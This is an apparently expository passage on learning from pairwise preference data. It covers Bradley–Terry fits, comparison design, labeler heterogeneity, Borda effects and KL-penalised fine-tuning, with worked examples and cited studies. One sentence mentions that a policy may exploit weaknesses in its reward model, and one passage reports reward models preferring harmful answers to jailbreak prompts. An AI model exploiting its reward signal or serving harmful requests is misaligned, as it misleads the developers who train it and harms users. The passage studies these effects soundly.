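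Shah and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons, the expected squared error of the maximum-likelihood estimates, added up over all items, is at most

constant × s² × d ÷ (λ₂ × n)

where d is the number of items, n is the number of comparisons and s is the noise scale. The constant depends on how far apart the utilities are relative to the noise. The largest possible λ₂ is 2 ÷ (d − 1), which a developer gets by comparing all pairs equally often. The total squared error then grows with d² ÷ n, so twice as many items need four times as many comparisons for the same total error, or twice as many for the same error per item.

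The table shows three ways to distribute 120 comparisons across four closely matched items. In the star design, every comparison includes the same central item. The last two columns give the typical error in an estimated utility gap.

| Design | λ₂ | Error for a compared pair | Error for the worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.195 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Star | 0.333 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| All pairs | 0.667 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

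Comparing all pairs gives each pair only 20 comparisons instead of 40, but the indirect evidence makes up the difference exactly. In the chain, errors accumulate from link to link, so the gap between the items at its two ends is the least certain.

λ₂ describes only the worst pattern of errors, so it overstates how many comparisons the chain needs. Going by λ₂ alone, the chain would need 3.4 times as many as all pairs to be equally accurate. Shah and colleagues proved that when the gaps are measured directly as numbers, the total error depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues, and they conjecture that the same holds for comparisons. By that measure, the chain needs 1.7 times as many comparisons as all pairs, and the star needs 1.5 times as many. With 100 items, the star needs about twice as many, but the chain needs 34 times as many. The complete graph and the star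 also had the lowest errors in their simulations.

In a star design, a developer compares every model with one fixed baseline. This works well as long as the baseline is about as good as the other models. If it is much worse, nearly every model wins nearly every comparison, and the results provide little information about which model is best.

If two groups of items each have plenty of comparisons inside them but only one pair links them, the design does about as badly as a chain. With ten labels on that pair, the gap between the groups is uncertain by at least 0.63, however many labels there are within each group. This can easily happen when two teams label separate batches, and putting more shared items in both batches fixes it.

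Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical as the number of items grows, since 1,000 items form 499,500 pairs. When the number of comparisons is limited, Shah and colleagues recommend a sparse expander, a graph in which each item has only a few partners but every large group is well connected to the rest. Pairing each item with ten others at random usually produces a graph close to an expander, and for 1,000 items it uses only 5,000 pairs.

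### When only the order or the top few matter

Small errors in the utilities are harmless if the developer only wants the order, or just the best few items. Suppose she labels all six pairs of the running example equally often and wants to be right about 95% of the time. The number of labels depends heavily on what she wants to know:

- which response is worst: about 24 labels
- which response is best: about 180
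- the full order: about 240

D is easy to identify as the worst response because it is far behind the others. Finding the best response requires telling A and B apart, and finding the full order also requires telling B and C apart.

With equal numbers of labels on every pair, the fitted Bradley–Terry order is simply the order of total wins, so she could count wins and skip the fitting. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that counting is close to the best possible method even if no utilities lie behind the labels. They define an item's score as its chance of beating a randomly chosen item. Counting finds the top k items almost without fail if the scores of items k and k + 1 differ by at least

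8 × √(log d ÷ m)

where m is the average number of comparisons per item and each pair is equally likely to be compared. If the difference is less than a seventh of √(log d ÷ m), every method will fail at least one time in seven on some sets of items.

The bounds are too far apart to use for planning. With 100 items and a score difference of 0.1, the first bound requires about 29,500 comparisons per item, while the second shows only that the minimum is at least about 9. An ordinary calculation for the two items on either side of the cut gives at most 135 comparisons each to order them correctly 95% of the time. More are needed when several items lie near the cut, and the simplest way to find the number is to run a simulation with a realistic spread of utilities.

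The theory is more useful for showing how the number of labels needed grows. Nguyen (2022), in *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data*, extends the result to choices from larger sets and finds that the total number of labels grows with d log d if the gap at the cut stays the same. Going from 100 to 200 items then takes 2.3 times as many labels. But if the new items fall within the same range of quality, the gaps halve and the number of labels rises another fourfold. Ranking thousands of responses exactly is therefore rarely practical, but roughly dividing them into good and bad may be. Nguyen also finds that letting people pick the best from a larger set reduces the number of choices needed, with diminishing returns, though the analysis does not count the extra reading each choice requires.

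Shah and Wainwright tested counting on simulated comparisons of 500 items and found that, with enough data, it identified the top 125 every time under five different models. Spectral MLE, which is based on the Bradley–Terry model, was just as accurate on Bradley–Terry and Thurstone data, but it failed when a single item broke transitivity and took about 100,000 times as long to run. Counting had an advantage in the simulations where items had no underlying utilities, because the researchers defined the true order by win rates, which counting estimates directly. Counting also did better than Spectral MLE on three sets of crowd workers' judgements with known answers, although the largest set had only 16 items.

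Counting, like Sun and colleagues' classifier, can get the order wrong if some items face stronger opponents than others. It also doesn't estimate the size of the utility gaps.

### Pairs for training a reward model

A reward model must score responses that appeared in no comparison, so links between individual items no longer describe how well the data cover the problem. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends connectivity by comparing whole utility functions. Connectivity is low when two utilities that the model could learn nearly agree on the training pairs but differ on the test responses. This can happen when both responses in every training pair contain the same amount of padding. For a fixed list of items, this measure of connectivity reduces to λ₂.

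The other quantity in their theory is the margin, which is the true utility gap between two responses. For any threshold k, they prove that

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a margin of at least k − error term ÷ (k² × connectivity)

where the error term shrinks as comparisons accumulate and grows with the flexibility of the model. An estimate can be fairly inaccurate and still get the order right if the responses are far apart.

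Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 16 simulated items and a small neural network as the true utility. When they spaced the utilities evenly without changing their order, which widened the smallest gaps, the learned model ordered more pairs correctly. The gain was largest with few comparisons.

They then kept the utility fixed and varied the losing responses from easy negatives, which have low utility, to hard negatives, which have high utility. Both extremes lowered connectivity and accuracy. At the hardest setting, a response with a utility of 0.5 was about 3,000 times as likely as one with a utility of 0 to be drawn as the loser, so most comparisons involved the same few losers. Choosing the losing responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the utility gaps were wide. When the gaps were narrow, the main obstacle was noise in the labels.

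In a test on real data, they trained one reward model on each of four datasets, using 10,000 comparisons per dataset and fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on general instructions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, using new labels from an existing reward model.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
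| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a dataset needs both wide margins and good connectivity. SHP had the best connectivity but narrow margins, while the two safety-focused datasets had wide margins but poor connectivity to general instructions. These results fit the conclusion, but they come from only four datasets. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompt, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed Anthropic's data despite being lower on both measures. The best-supported practical lesson is to collect comparisons on prompts and responses like those the reward model will have to judge. Connectivity may help a developer choose between datasets that look suitable.

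### Letting earlier labels choose the next pair

In active selection, the analyst fits a model to the labels so far, uses it to pick the next pairs, and repeats. This could save many labels. If she knew in advance that the order was probably A, B, C, D, she could confirm it 95% of the time with about 140 labels (65 each on A–B and B–C, and 11 on C–D), instead of the 240 needed when every pair gets the same number. But this same chain gave very poor estimates of the utilities, so the best choice of pairs depends on whether she needs the order or the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

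Most methods choose pairs to reduce overall uncertainty. A D-optimal design picks pairs that shrink the region of plausible model weights, and a G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any predicted gap between two items. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both use only the width of a confidence interval, not its location. Suppose the confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.0 to 4.0 for A and D, and from −0.3 to 1.3 for A and B. The first interval is wider, but all of it is above zero, so A is almost certainly better than D. Labels on A and B are more useful because their order is still uncertain. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its gap and focus on the pair with the largest ratio. They report better reward-model accuracy and best-of-N choices than existing methods on real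 preference data.

The theory assumes that no two responses are exactly tied. In practice, some pairs are so close that the method could use hundreds of labels to resolve a difference too small to matter. A simple safeguard is to stop labeling a pair once its whole interval lies within, say, 0.2 of zero.

Choosing only close pairs has other drawbacks. Such pairs reveal almost nothing about how careless the raters are. If the comparisons link only items of similar quality, wide gaps have to be estimated by adding up many small, uncertain ones. And a reward model trained only on pairs of good answers may never learn what makes an answer bad. Including some random pairs guards against all these problems and also provides a fair test set.

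Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) tested active selection on people in *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*. They asked 3,510 American academics to compare journals and conferences in which they would like to publish. The software began with random pairs, then matched winners with winners and losers with losers, and finally paired items of similar estimated rank. About 300 people also judged every possible pair on their list, so the researchers could compare the actual sequence with random reorderings of the same answers. Rankings from the actual sequence approached the final ranking faster and predicted the remaining answers better. The prediction result may overstate the advantage, since asking the hard questions first leaves easier ones to predict. Chatbot comparisons are also much noisier than these, in which only 3.3% of answers contradicted the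 person's own fitted ranking.

Recent experiments with language models are less encouraging about active selection. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on AI-judged comparisons between the models' own latest responses. They chose pairs either at random or with an active method that favoured prompts with unpredictable responses. Compared with random selection, the active method made little or no difference to how often the fine-tuned model beat its starting version, and each round took about 20 times as long. They suggest that random pairs work well because fresh responses from a capable model are already varied and relevant enough.

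The exception was Gemma-2B, the most fragile model, when trained to be harmless. Its average score on general ability tests fell by 10 to 12 points with random pairs, depending on the judge, but hardly changed with active selection. The results varied so much that the average drop mostly reflects a few runs in which the score collapsed.

The study doesn't settle the question, because it tested only one active method. After choosing the prompts, that method picked the two responses that the policy rated furthest apart, which is almost the opposite of Zhao and Jun's approach. The study's findings and theirs may therefore both be right for the methods tested. Random pairs from the current policy are a sensible default, and an active method should beat them in a pilot that counts computing time as well as labels before replacing them. Active selection is more promising for a short list of items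 where each label requires an expert's time.

### A second label or a new pair

A developer who can afford 30,000 labels could collect one label on each of 30,000 pairs or three on each of 10,000. For a fixed list of items, the choice hardly matters if the pairs are spread evenly. Shah and Wainwright's bounds depend only on the number of comparisons per item, counting repeats.

For a reward model, new pairs are usually better if labelers share one utility. Suppose the analyst wants to know how much padding lowers an answer's utility. Each pair gives a slightly different answer because prompts differ, and each label adds noise. If she collects N labels in total, with r on each pair, the variance of her estimate is roughly

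(r × variation between pairs + label noise) ÷ N

Labeling the same pair again reduces only the label noise, while labeling a new pair reduces that noise just as much and also averages out differences between prompts. If the variance between prompts is 1 and the label noise variance is 4, which is roughly right for close pairs, collecting three labels per pair gives an estimate with 40% higher variance than collecting the same total number of labels with one per pair. Taking the majority of the three labels makes the estimate worse still, because it discards the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 vote.

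With the same numbers, the best choice changes to two labels per pair if preparing a pair costs as much as labeling it once. Generating two chatbot responses normally costs much less than having a person compare them, but generating two long research reports might not.

Labeling the same pair several times is worthwhile in test data, where it raises the maximum accuracy a model can score. A developer also needs some repeated labels to estimate how noisy the labels are and to find careless labelers, and needs more if labelers may have different preferences. Several labels on each of a few hundred pairs can serve these purposes, and the other pairs can have one label each.

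## When the labels do not come from one utility

So far, we have treated differences between labelers as noise around one shared utility, but people may also want different things from an answer. Suppose 70% of those who ask why the sky is blue want a quick answer, and for them the clear answer A is better than the wordy answer B by 1.0. The other 30% are revising for an exam and want B's extra detail, so for them B is better by 3.0. Everyone has a noise scale of 1.

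People in the larger group prefer A 73.1% of the time, and those in the smaller group prefer it 4.7% of the time. If an analyst pools their labels, A's share is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

A wins 52.6% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts its utility 0.10 above B's. But the average utility gap is

0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 3.0 = −0.2

so B is better on average. The fit has the order wrong, and more labels would only make the analyst more confident in it.

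The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens as the utility gap widens. A gap of 1 moves the choice probability 23 points away from 50%, and a gap of 3 moves it 45 points, so the exam students care three times as much but have only about twice the influence per person. Pooled labels therefore give the average choice probability, not the average gap. We could calculate the average gap from A's share of the votes only if the probability rose in a straight line with the gap.

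The developer can find evidence of heterogeneity by asking people the same question twice. In this population, two people agree about A and B 50% of the time, but one person repeats her answer 70% of the time. If everyone shared a utility gap of 0.10, both figures would be 50%. A labeler with no preference would also repeat herself only half the time. People who agree with themselves more than with each other probably have different preferences, provided they have forgotten their first answers.

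### Hidden context and Borda counts

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity, her mood, and the instructions she followed. Its hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have well-off parents and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The few who need a grant benefit greatly from the information, but the comparisons teach the chatbot to leave it out.

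Bradley–Terry training provably orders responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any utility. Ordering by Borda count is the same as ordering by total wins, but it has surprising consequences when people disagree.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, while the other 40% find A too technical and rank them B, C, A. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume nobody makes mistakes.

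| Response | Beats the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% and 0% | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B has the higher Borda count, because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer removes C from the data, A comes first. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other options are in the data, even though nobody's preference between them has changed.

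Borda counts also reward dishonesty. If the 60% who like A claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40% and A comes first. Labelers paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but people who want to influence a public chatbot might.

These problems don't arise in every mixed population. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the fitted order matches the order of average utilities if opinions vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response. The sky example doesn't meet this condition because many people have mild preferences on one side and a few have strong ones on the other. The gap is 1.2 above its average for 70% of people and 2.8 below it for the rest.

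Average utility may not always be the better target. Borda counts give less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the students who need grants but also limits the influence of a few fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Why more people don't help

With one comparison per person, it may be impossible for any method to find the average utility from the data. In the population above, 70% favour A by 1.0 and 30% favour B by 3.0. Suppose that in another population everyone favours A by 0.10. Each label has a 52.6% chance of favouring A in both populations, so the labels have the same distribution however many people take part. But the better answer on average is B in the first population and A in the second.

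Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility this can cost. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility anyone could achieve divided by the average utility that a method does achieve, in the worst case. A ratio needs a zero point, so they set the lowest possible utility to 0. If R is the highest possible utility divided by the noise scale, then with one comparison per person and many responses to choose from, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

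(R ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−R)) ÷ (1 − exp(−R))

This is 1.08 for an R of 1, 2.5 for an R of 5, and 5.0 for an R of 10. The unavoidable loss is small when utilities span no more than one noise scale, but it becomes serious when some people's preferences are so strong that they choose almost without error.

The proof constructs a population in which either response is equally likely to win any comparison. For an R of 5, suppose one person in five has a utility of 5 for a special response and 0 for the rest, while everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.5 for each of the others. The special response then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because a few people strongly favour it and many slightly oppose it. A tiny change to the size of the minority makes it exactly half. The special response has an average utility of 1.0, against 0.4 for each of the others, but no method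 can do better than guessing from the labels which response it is.

The result is weaker if each person makes two or more comparisons. The limit then applies only to methods, such as the usual way of training a reward model, that rarely choose a response that would lose a majority vote against each of the others. Other methods might do better by using patterns within each person's answers.

### Asking the same person again

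In the sky example, such patterns distinguish the two populations that looked identical with one label per person. When each person judges the pair twice, people repeat their answers 70% of the time in one population and 50% in the other. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many repeats are enough to rank chatbots by average utility.

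The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility gap from her repeated labels and average the estimates. This works poorly because the estimates are biased. For example, if the analyst knows that no gap can exceed 1 and a person's true gap is 1, random error can lower the estimate but not raise it. The bias shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats, so detecting a difference half as large in average utility between two chatbots takes four times as many repeats.

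A different formula removes most of the bias. If a person prefers A in w of d comparisons, her estimated gap is

s × (H(w) − H(d − w))

where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H(0) = 0. Someone who picks A in four of five comparisons gets an estimate of 2.08 − 1 = 1.08, and someone who picks it every time gets 2.28 instead of infinity. For the sky example, with an unlimited number of people, the average estimates are:

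| Labels per person | Estimated average gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 8 | −0.01 |
| 12 | −0.07 |
| 20 | −0.13 |
| True value | −0.20 |

Getting the order right takes eight labels per person on the same pair, and even 20 leave the gap a third too small. An analyst who knew there were exactly two groups could in principle manage with three labels per person, because these give enough separate frequencies to solve for both groups' preferences and the size of one group. Aiyer and Shao's method makes no such assumption about how people differ.

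They prove that the number of repeats needed per person and task grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two chatbots, so halving Δ adds a roughly fixed number of labels per person. They also prove that no method can avoid this logarithmic growth. With d labels per person, two populations can produce identical data and still have opposite average preferences, but the largest possible gap between them shrinks exponentially as d increases.

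This helps mainly when labels are noisy relative to people's preferences. By the bound in the proof, halving Δ adds about two labels per person if the widest gap is 1 noise scale, about 14 if it is 3, and about 100 if it is 5. The logarithmic growth applies only to repeats, while the number of people and tasks still grows with 1/Δ², as in any survey.

A randomised version of the method needs fewer labels on average. For each person and task, the software randomly chooses how many labels to use, usually one or two, and gives extra weight to the rare cases with many labels. The average number of labels stays roughly constant as Δ shrinks, although a few people must still answer many times.

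Aiyer and Shao simulated ranking five chatbots. In one set of simulations they kept Δ at 0.015 and varied how much people disagreed, and in another they reduced Δ from 0.06 to 0.002. The randomised method used between 1 and 2.24 labels per person and task on average. They then built a more realistic population from real Arena votes by sorting the prompts into 30 groups, fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each, and treating the results as the true utilities. All the repeated votes were still simulated. When they chose the mix of prompts to make the simple averaging method fail, it needed many more repeats, while the other methods were barely affected.

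The assumption that repeated labels are independent is doubtful with real people, because someone who sees the same two answers eight times will remember what she chose. Few existing datasets have enough repeated labels to test this. An early release of Arena's data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user across all prompts.

The more fundamental assumption is that everyone has the same known noise scale. As with the two labeling teams in the section on noise models, even repeated labels can't distinguish a strong preference from a consistent one. If the exam students favoured B by only 1.0 but had a noise scale of one third, their labels would look the same, yet the average gap would be 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.4 in favour of A. An analyst who averages utilities across people assumes that consistency measures how much they care. She could check this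 against data other than comparisons, such as how much people would pay for the better answer, although that also depends on how rich they are.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Training produces a utility even when no single utility fits the data. Pukdee and colleagues ask when a Bradley–Terry model can represent a set of preferences. For each prompt, every response must have a fixed strength, as in Zermelo's chess model, and these strengths must give the right odds for every compared pair.

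The Bradley–Terry model always fits the comparisons exactly if, for a given prompt, the winner and loser in each record are drawn independently. Suppose 50% of the winners are A, 30% B and 20% C, while 20% of the losers are A, 30% B and 50% C. Each response's utility is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share among winners to its share among losers, which gives 0.92 for A, 0 for B and −0.92 for C. A beats C in a record with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and C beats A with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A therefore wins 86% of its comparisons with C, as the model predicts from the utility gap of 1.83.

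A developer can easily break the condition by editing the rejected response to make the preferred one, for instance by correcting a mistake, because the winner then depends on the loser. Pukdee and colleagues treat this dependence as a warning sign. It doesn't prove there is a problem, because if each corrected response is compared only with its own original, some set of utilities will always fit the labels. Contradictions can appear when the same responses are also compared with others, as with the corrected typo in the section on noise models.

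They also show what training finds when the condition fails. It minimises the average KL divergence between the real choice probabilities and the model's predictions, where KL divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another. The average gives more weight to pairs that labelers compare more often. For the population in which 60% rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, with equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the closest model is:

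| Pair | Real share | Closest Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model is about 18 points off on every pair and ranks B first, as the Borda counts do. If labelers compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the closest model would give A a 58% chance of beating B, and A would come first. The ranking would change without any change in the labelers' preferences, because the developer chose to compare one pair more often.

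The public leaderboard Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with many different tasks, and it compares new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others. Gölz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such uneven pairing can rank a chatbot first even if its average utility is lower than another's by an arbitrarily large factor. They don't estimate how far Arena's actual ranking is from a ranking by average utility.

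To check their theory, Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences. The first followed a Bradley–Terry model. The second did not, but the Bradley–Terry model that fit it best was the one used for the first set. They trained a small network on each set and measured the typical error in its utilities relative to that model, and the average error in its predicted choice probabilities.

| Comparisons | Utility error, model true | Utility error, model false | Probability error, model true | Probability error, model false |
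|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The network approached the same utilities in both cases, but the error in its predicted probabilities stayed high when no utility fitted the labels. A developer who checked only the utilities would therefore have missed the problem. To look for the same pattern in real data, a developer can label a few hundred pairs many times each and check whether more training data brings the predictions closer to the observed shares. If it doesn't, the cause may be heterogeneity or a network that is too simple.

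### When the majority's preferences form a cycle

A group can have cyclic preferences even if nobody in it does. Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same utility, as if nobody had any preference.

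If three people each rank three answers at random, the majority preferences form a cycle 1 time in 18. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that with only three labelers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Real preferences are less random because nearly everyone prefers a right answer to a wrong one, so cycles among the best few answers may be much rarer.

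Xiao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on comparisons works well, even though the reward model can miss a Condorcet winner, because developers usually collect only one label per pair. If every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, a response that beats all the others in the data has won every comparison it appeared in. The Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by total wins, so this response comes first.

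The theorem is correct, but its "majority" is a majority of the recorded labels. In the population where 60% rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, suppose a different person labels each pair. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, B wins both of its own 40% of the time, and in the other 24% the labels form a cycle. The method therefore ranks A, the population's majority winner, first only 36% of the time, less often than B. If one person ranks all the responses, as for InstructGPT, the winner is that person's favourite. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts will also average over their labelers, which brings back the Borda count. The theorem thus explains less of the method's practical success than Xiao and colleagues suggest.

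One proposal for pairs with several labels is to replace those labels with a single label for the majority's choice. The fit then orders responses by how many others they beat by majority, which is the Copeland rule from social choice theory. With enough labelers, A beats both B and C and comes first. With three labelers per pair, A does so 42% of the time, compared with 36% with one. Keeping only the majority's choice also discards the size of each majority.

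### Remedies and the data they need

The remedies have different aims and require different data. Majority labels help a developer who wants to follow the majority, but they don't help the exam students in the sky example, because the majority already chooses A there.

| Remedy | Data needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels | Several labels per person on the same pair, and the noise scale | Proofs and simulated votes |
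| One utility per person or group | Who gave each label, and enough labels from each person or group | Simulated robots with scripted users |
| A distribution over utilities | Ordinary pooled labels | Reward models trained on Anthropic's data |
| Majority label for each pair | Labels from many people on each pair | Proof that a majority winner comes first |
| Preference model without a utility | Pooled labels on all the relevant pairs | Proofs about the worst case |

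If the chatbot can identify who is asking, the most direct remedy is to fit a separate utility to each group. Giving A to the 70% who want a quick answer and B to the exam students raises average utility by 0.7 over giving everyone B, and by 0.9 over giving everyone A. It also avoids weighing one person's utility against another's.

Each person provides few labels, so developers can share information across people by grouping those with similar preferences or by describing each person as a mixture of a few common types. Estimates for small groups may still be poor, and someone who fits no group gets answers meant for other people.

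Kim and Choi (2026) argue in *To Go Far, Go Together* that accurate personal reward models aren't enough either, because some are much harder to optimise than others. They simulated two kinds of robot and up to 100 scripted users, who preferred particular speeds and, in some tests, a certain height or level of energy use. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to each user's comparisons. Their method keeps each policy it has trained as a possible starting point for other users, instead of training every policy from the same starting point. Each user then gets the stored policy that her reward model rates highest.

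In the hopping-robot test with two kinds of preference and 12 simulated users, average satisfaction rose from 0.175 with the standard method to 0.328. When the users made mistakes, it rose from 0.163 to 0.340. Training took 1.1 hours instead of 2.6. Across all the tests, satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best competing method, and the worst-served users gained most. Each user was a formula with one or two preferences about movement, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is among chatbot users.

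If the developer doesn't know who gave each label, she can train the reward model to output a distribution over utilities. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

This is Thurstone's law with a separate standard deviation, σ, for each response. A large σ suggests that judgments of the response differ between people or labeling instructions. Another version gives each response a probability distribution over several evenly spaced utilities.

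They tested both versions in 2023 on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, without giving the reward model the criterion labelers had used for each pair. They estimated how much of the variation in utility the responses themselves explained. In the version with means and standard deviations, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for both together, so the method had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

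They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak and the more helpful response to an ordinary prompt.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
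| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Several utilities, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several utilities, judged by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using a distribution helped only when the researchers judged each response by the low end of its distribution. This penalises answers that are excellent by one criterion and terrible by another, such as helpful answers to dangerous questions. It would also penalise answers, such as jokes, that divide people for harmless reasons. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots fine-tuned with them.

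Predicting a distribution of utilities can't recover information that is missing from the labels, either. Many combinations of means and standard deviations could produce a pooled share of 52.6% for A, so which one the network predicts depends on the assumed shape of the distributions and on what it has learned from other prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always find the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons. The predicted standard deviation is useful for finding responses that people disagree about, but the predicted mean isn't a reliable estimate of average utility.

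The last remedy uses a preference model instead of a utility. The model takes two responses together as input and predicts how often people prefer one to the other, so it can represent cycles. Since there is no score to maximise, the developer looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any rival policy. This approach is called Nash learning from human feedback, after the Nash equilibrium in game theory. If people's preferences form the symmetric cycle above, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. If 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the policy always gives A.

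In the sky example it also always gives A, because A wins 52.6% of the time, so it repeats the mistake from the start of this section. But it has a better worst-case guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the lowest that any method can guarantee with one comparison per person, which is about 2.5 for an R of 5. Their upper bound for the usual reward model is the square of that, about 6.4, even without a KL penalty.

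The difference can become much larger when the policy has to stay close to a reference model. Suppose nearly all the comparisons pit A or B against a third response that the reference model almost never writes. If no single utility fits all the comparisons, training gives up accuracy on the rare pair A and B to fit the common pairs. But the policy can realistically choose only between A and B, so it may pick the one with much lower average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with R, while Nash learning keeps the same limit as before. Their example relies on a large mismatch between the compared responses and those the reference model writes, and they leave open how large the distortion can be without one. Collecting comparisons of the reference model's own responses therefore avoids the known cause of exponential distortion, whichever method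 the developer uses.

Some heterogeneity can be handled without these methods. If the students revising for an exam say so in their prompts, the context is no longer hidden, and an ordinary reward model can learn to prefer B for those prompts and A for the others. Before paying for repeated labels or personal models, a developer can check whether the prompts contain enough of the context that labelers considered.

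## Fine-tuning the language model on the comparisons

With estimated utilities in hand, a developer can change the policy so that it writes better responses more often. The usual objective is to maximise

average estimated utility − β × KL divergence from the reference model

Both terms are averages over responses that the policy generates. The KL divergence is the average of log(policy probability ÷ reference probability), using natural logarithms. Suppose the reference model gives the four answers about the sky equally often. A policy that always gives A has a KL divergence of log(1 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 1.39, and a policy with the same probabilities as the reference model has a divergence of zero.

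The penalty is there because the estimates are imperfect. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that without it, the policy may drift far from the reference model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

### The best policy under the penalty

For one prompt, write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y, ref(y) for the reference model's, and u(y) for the estimated utility. Now define a particular policy

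π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(u(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(u(y) ÷ β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

u(y) = β × log(π*(y) ÷ ref(y)) + β × log Z

If we substitute this for u(y) in the objective, it becomes

β × log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the solution.

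For the running example with a uniform reference model, it gives:

| β | A | B | C | D | Average utility | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 49% | 29% | 18% | 4% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 9% | 0.4% | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 87% | 12% | 2% | under 0.1% | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Utilities enter the formula only as u ÷ β, so doubling every estimated utility has the same effect as halving β. If the reward model's gaps between utilities are twice as wide as they should be, a developer who sets β to 1 gets the policy in the row for β = 0.5. A β that worked with one reward model may therefore not suit another. Adding a constant to all the utilities for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies exp(u ÷ β) and Z by the same factor.

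The row for β = 1 also gives the shares that Luce's axiom predicts for a labeler choosing the best of the four answers. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) generalize this connection in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. If labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the exponentials of the learned rewards are proportional to the probabilities that they would choose each response. A smaller β exaggerates those preferences, which is usually what a developer wants, since at β = 1 the model gives the wrong answer D 4% of the time.

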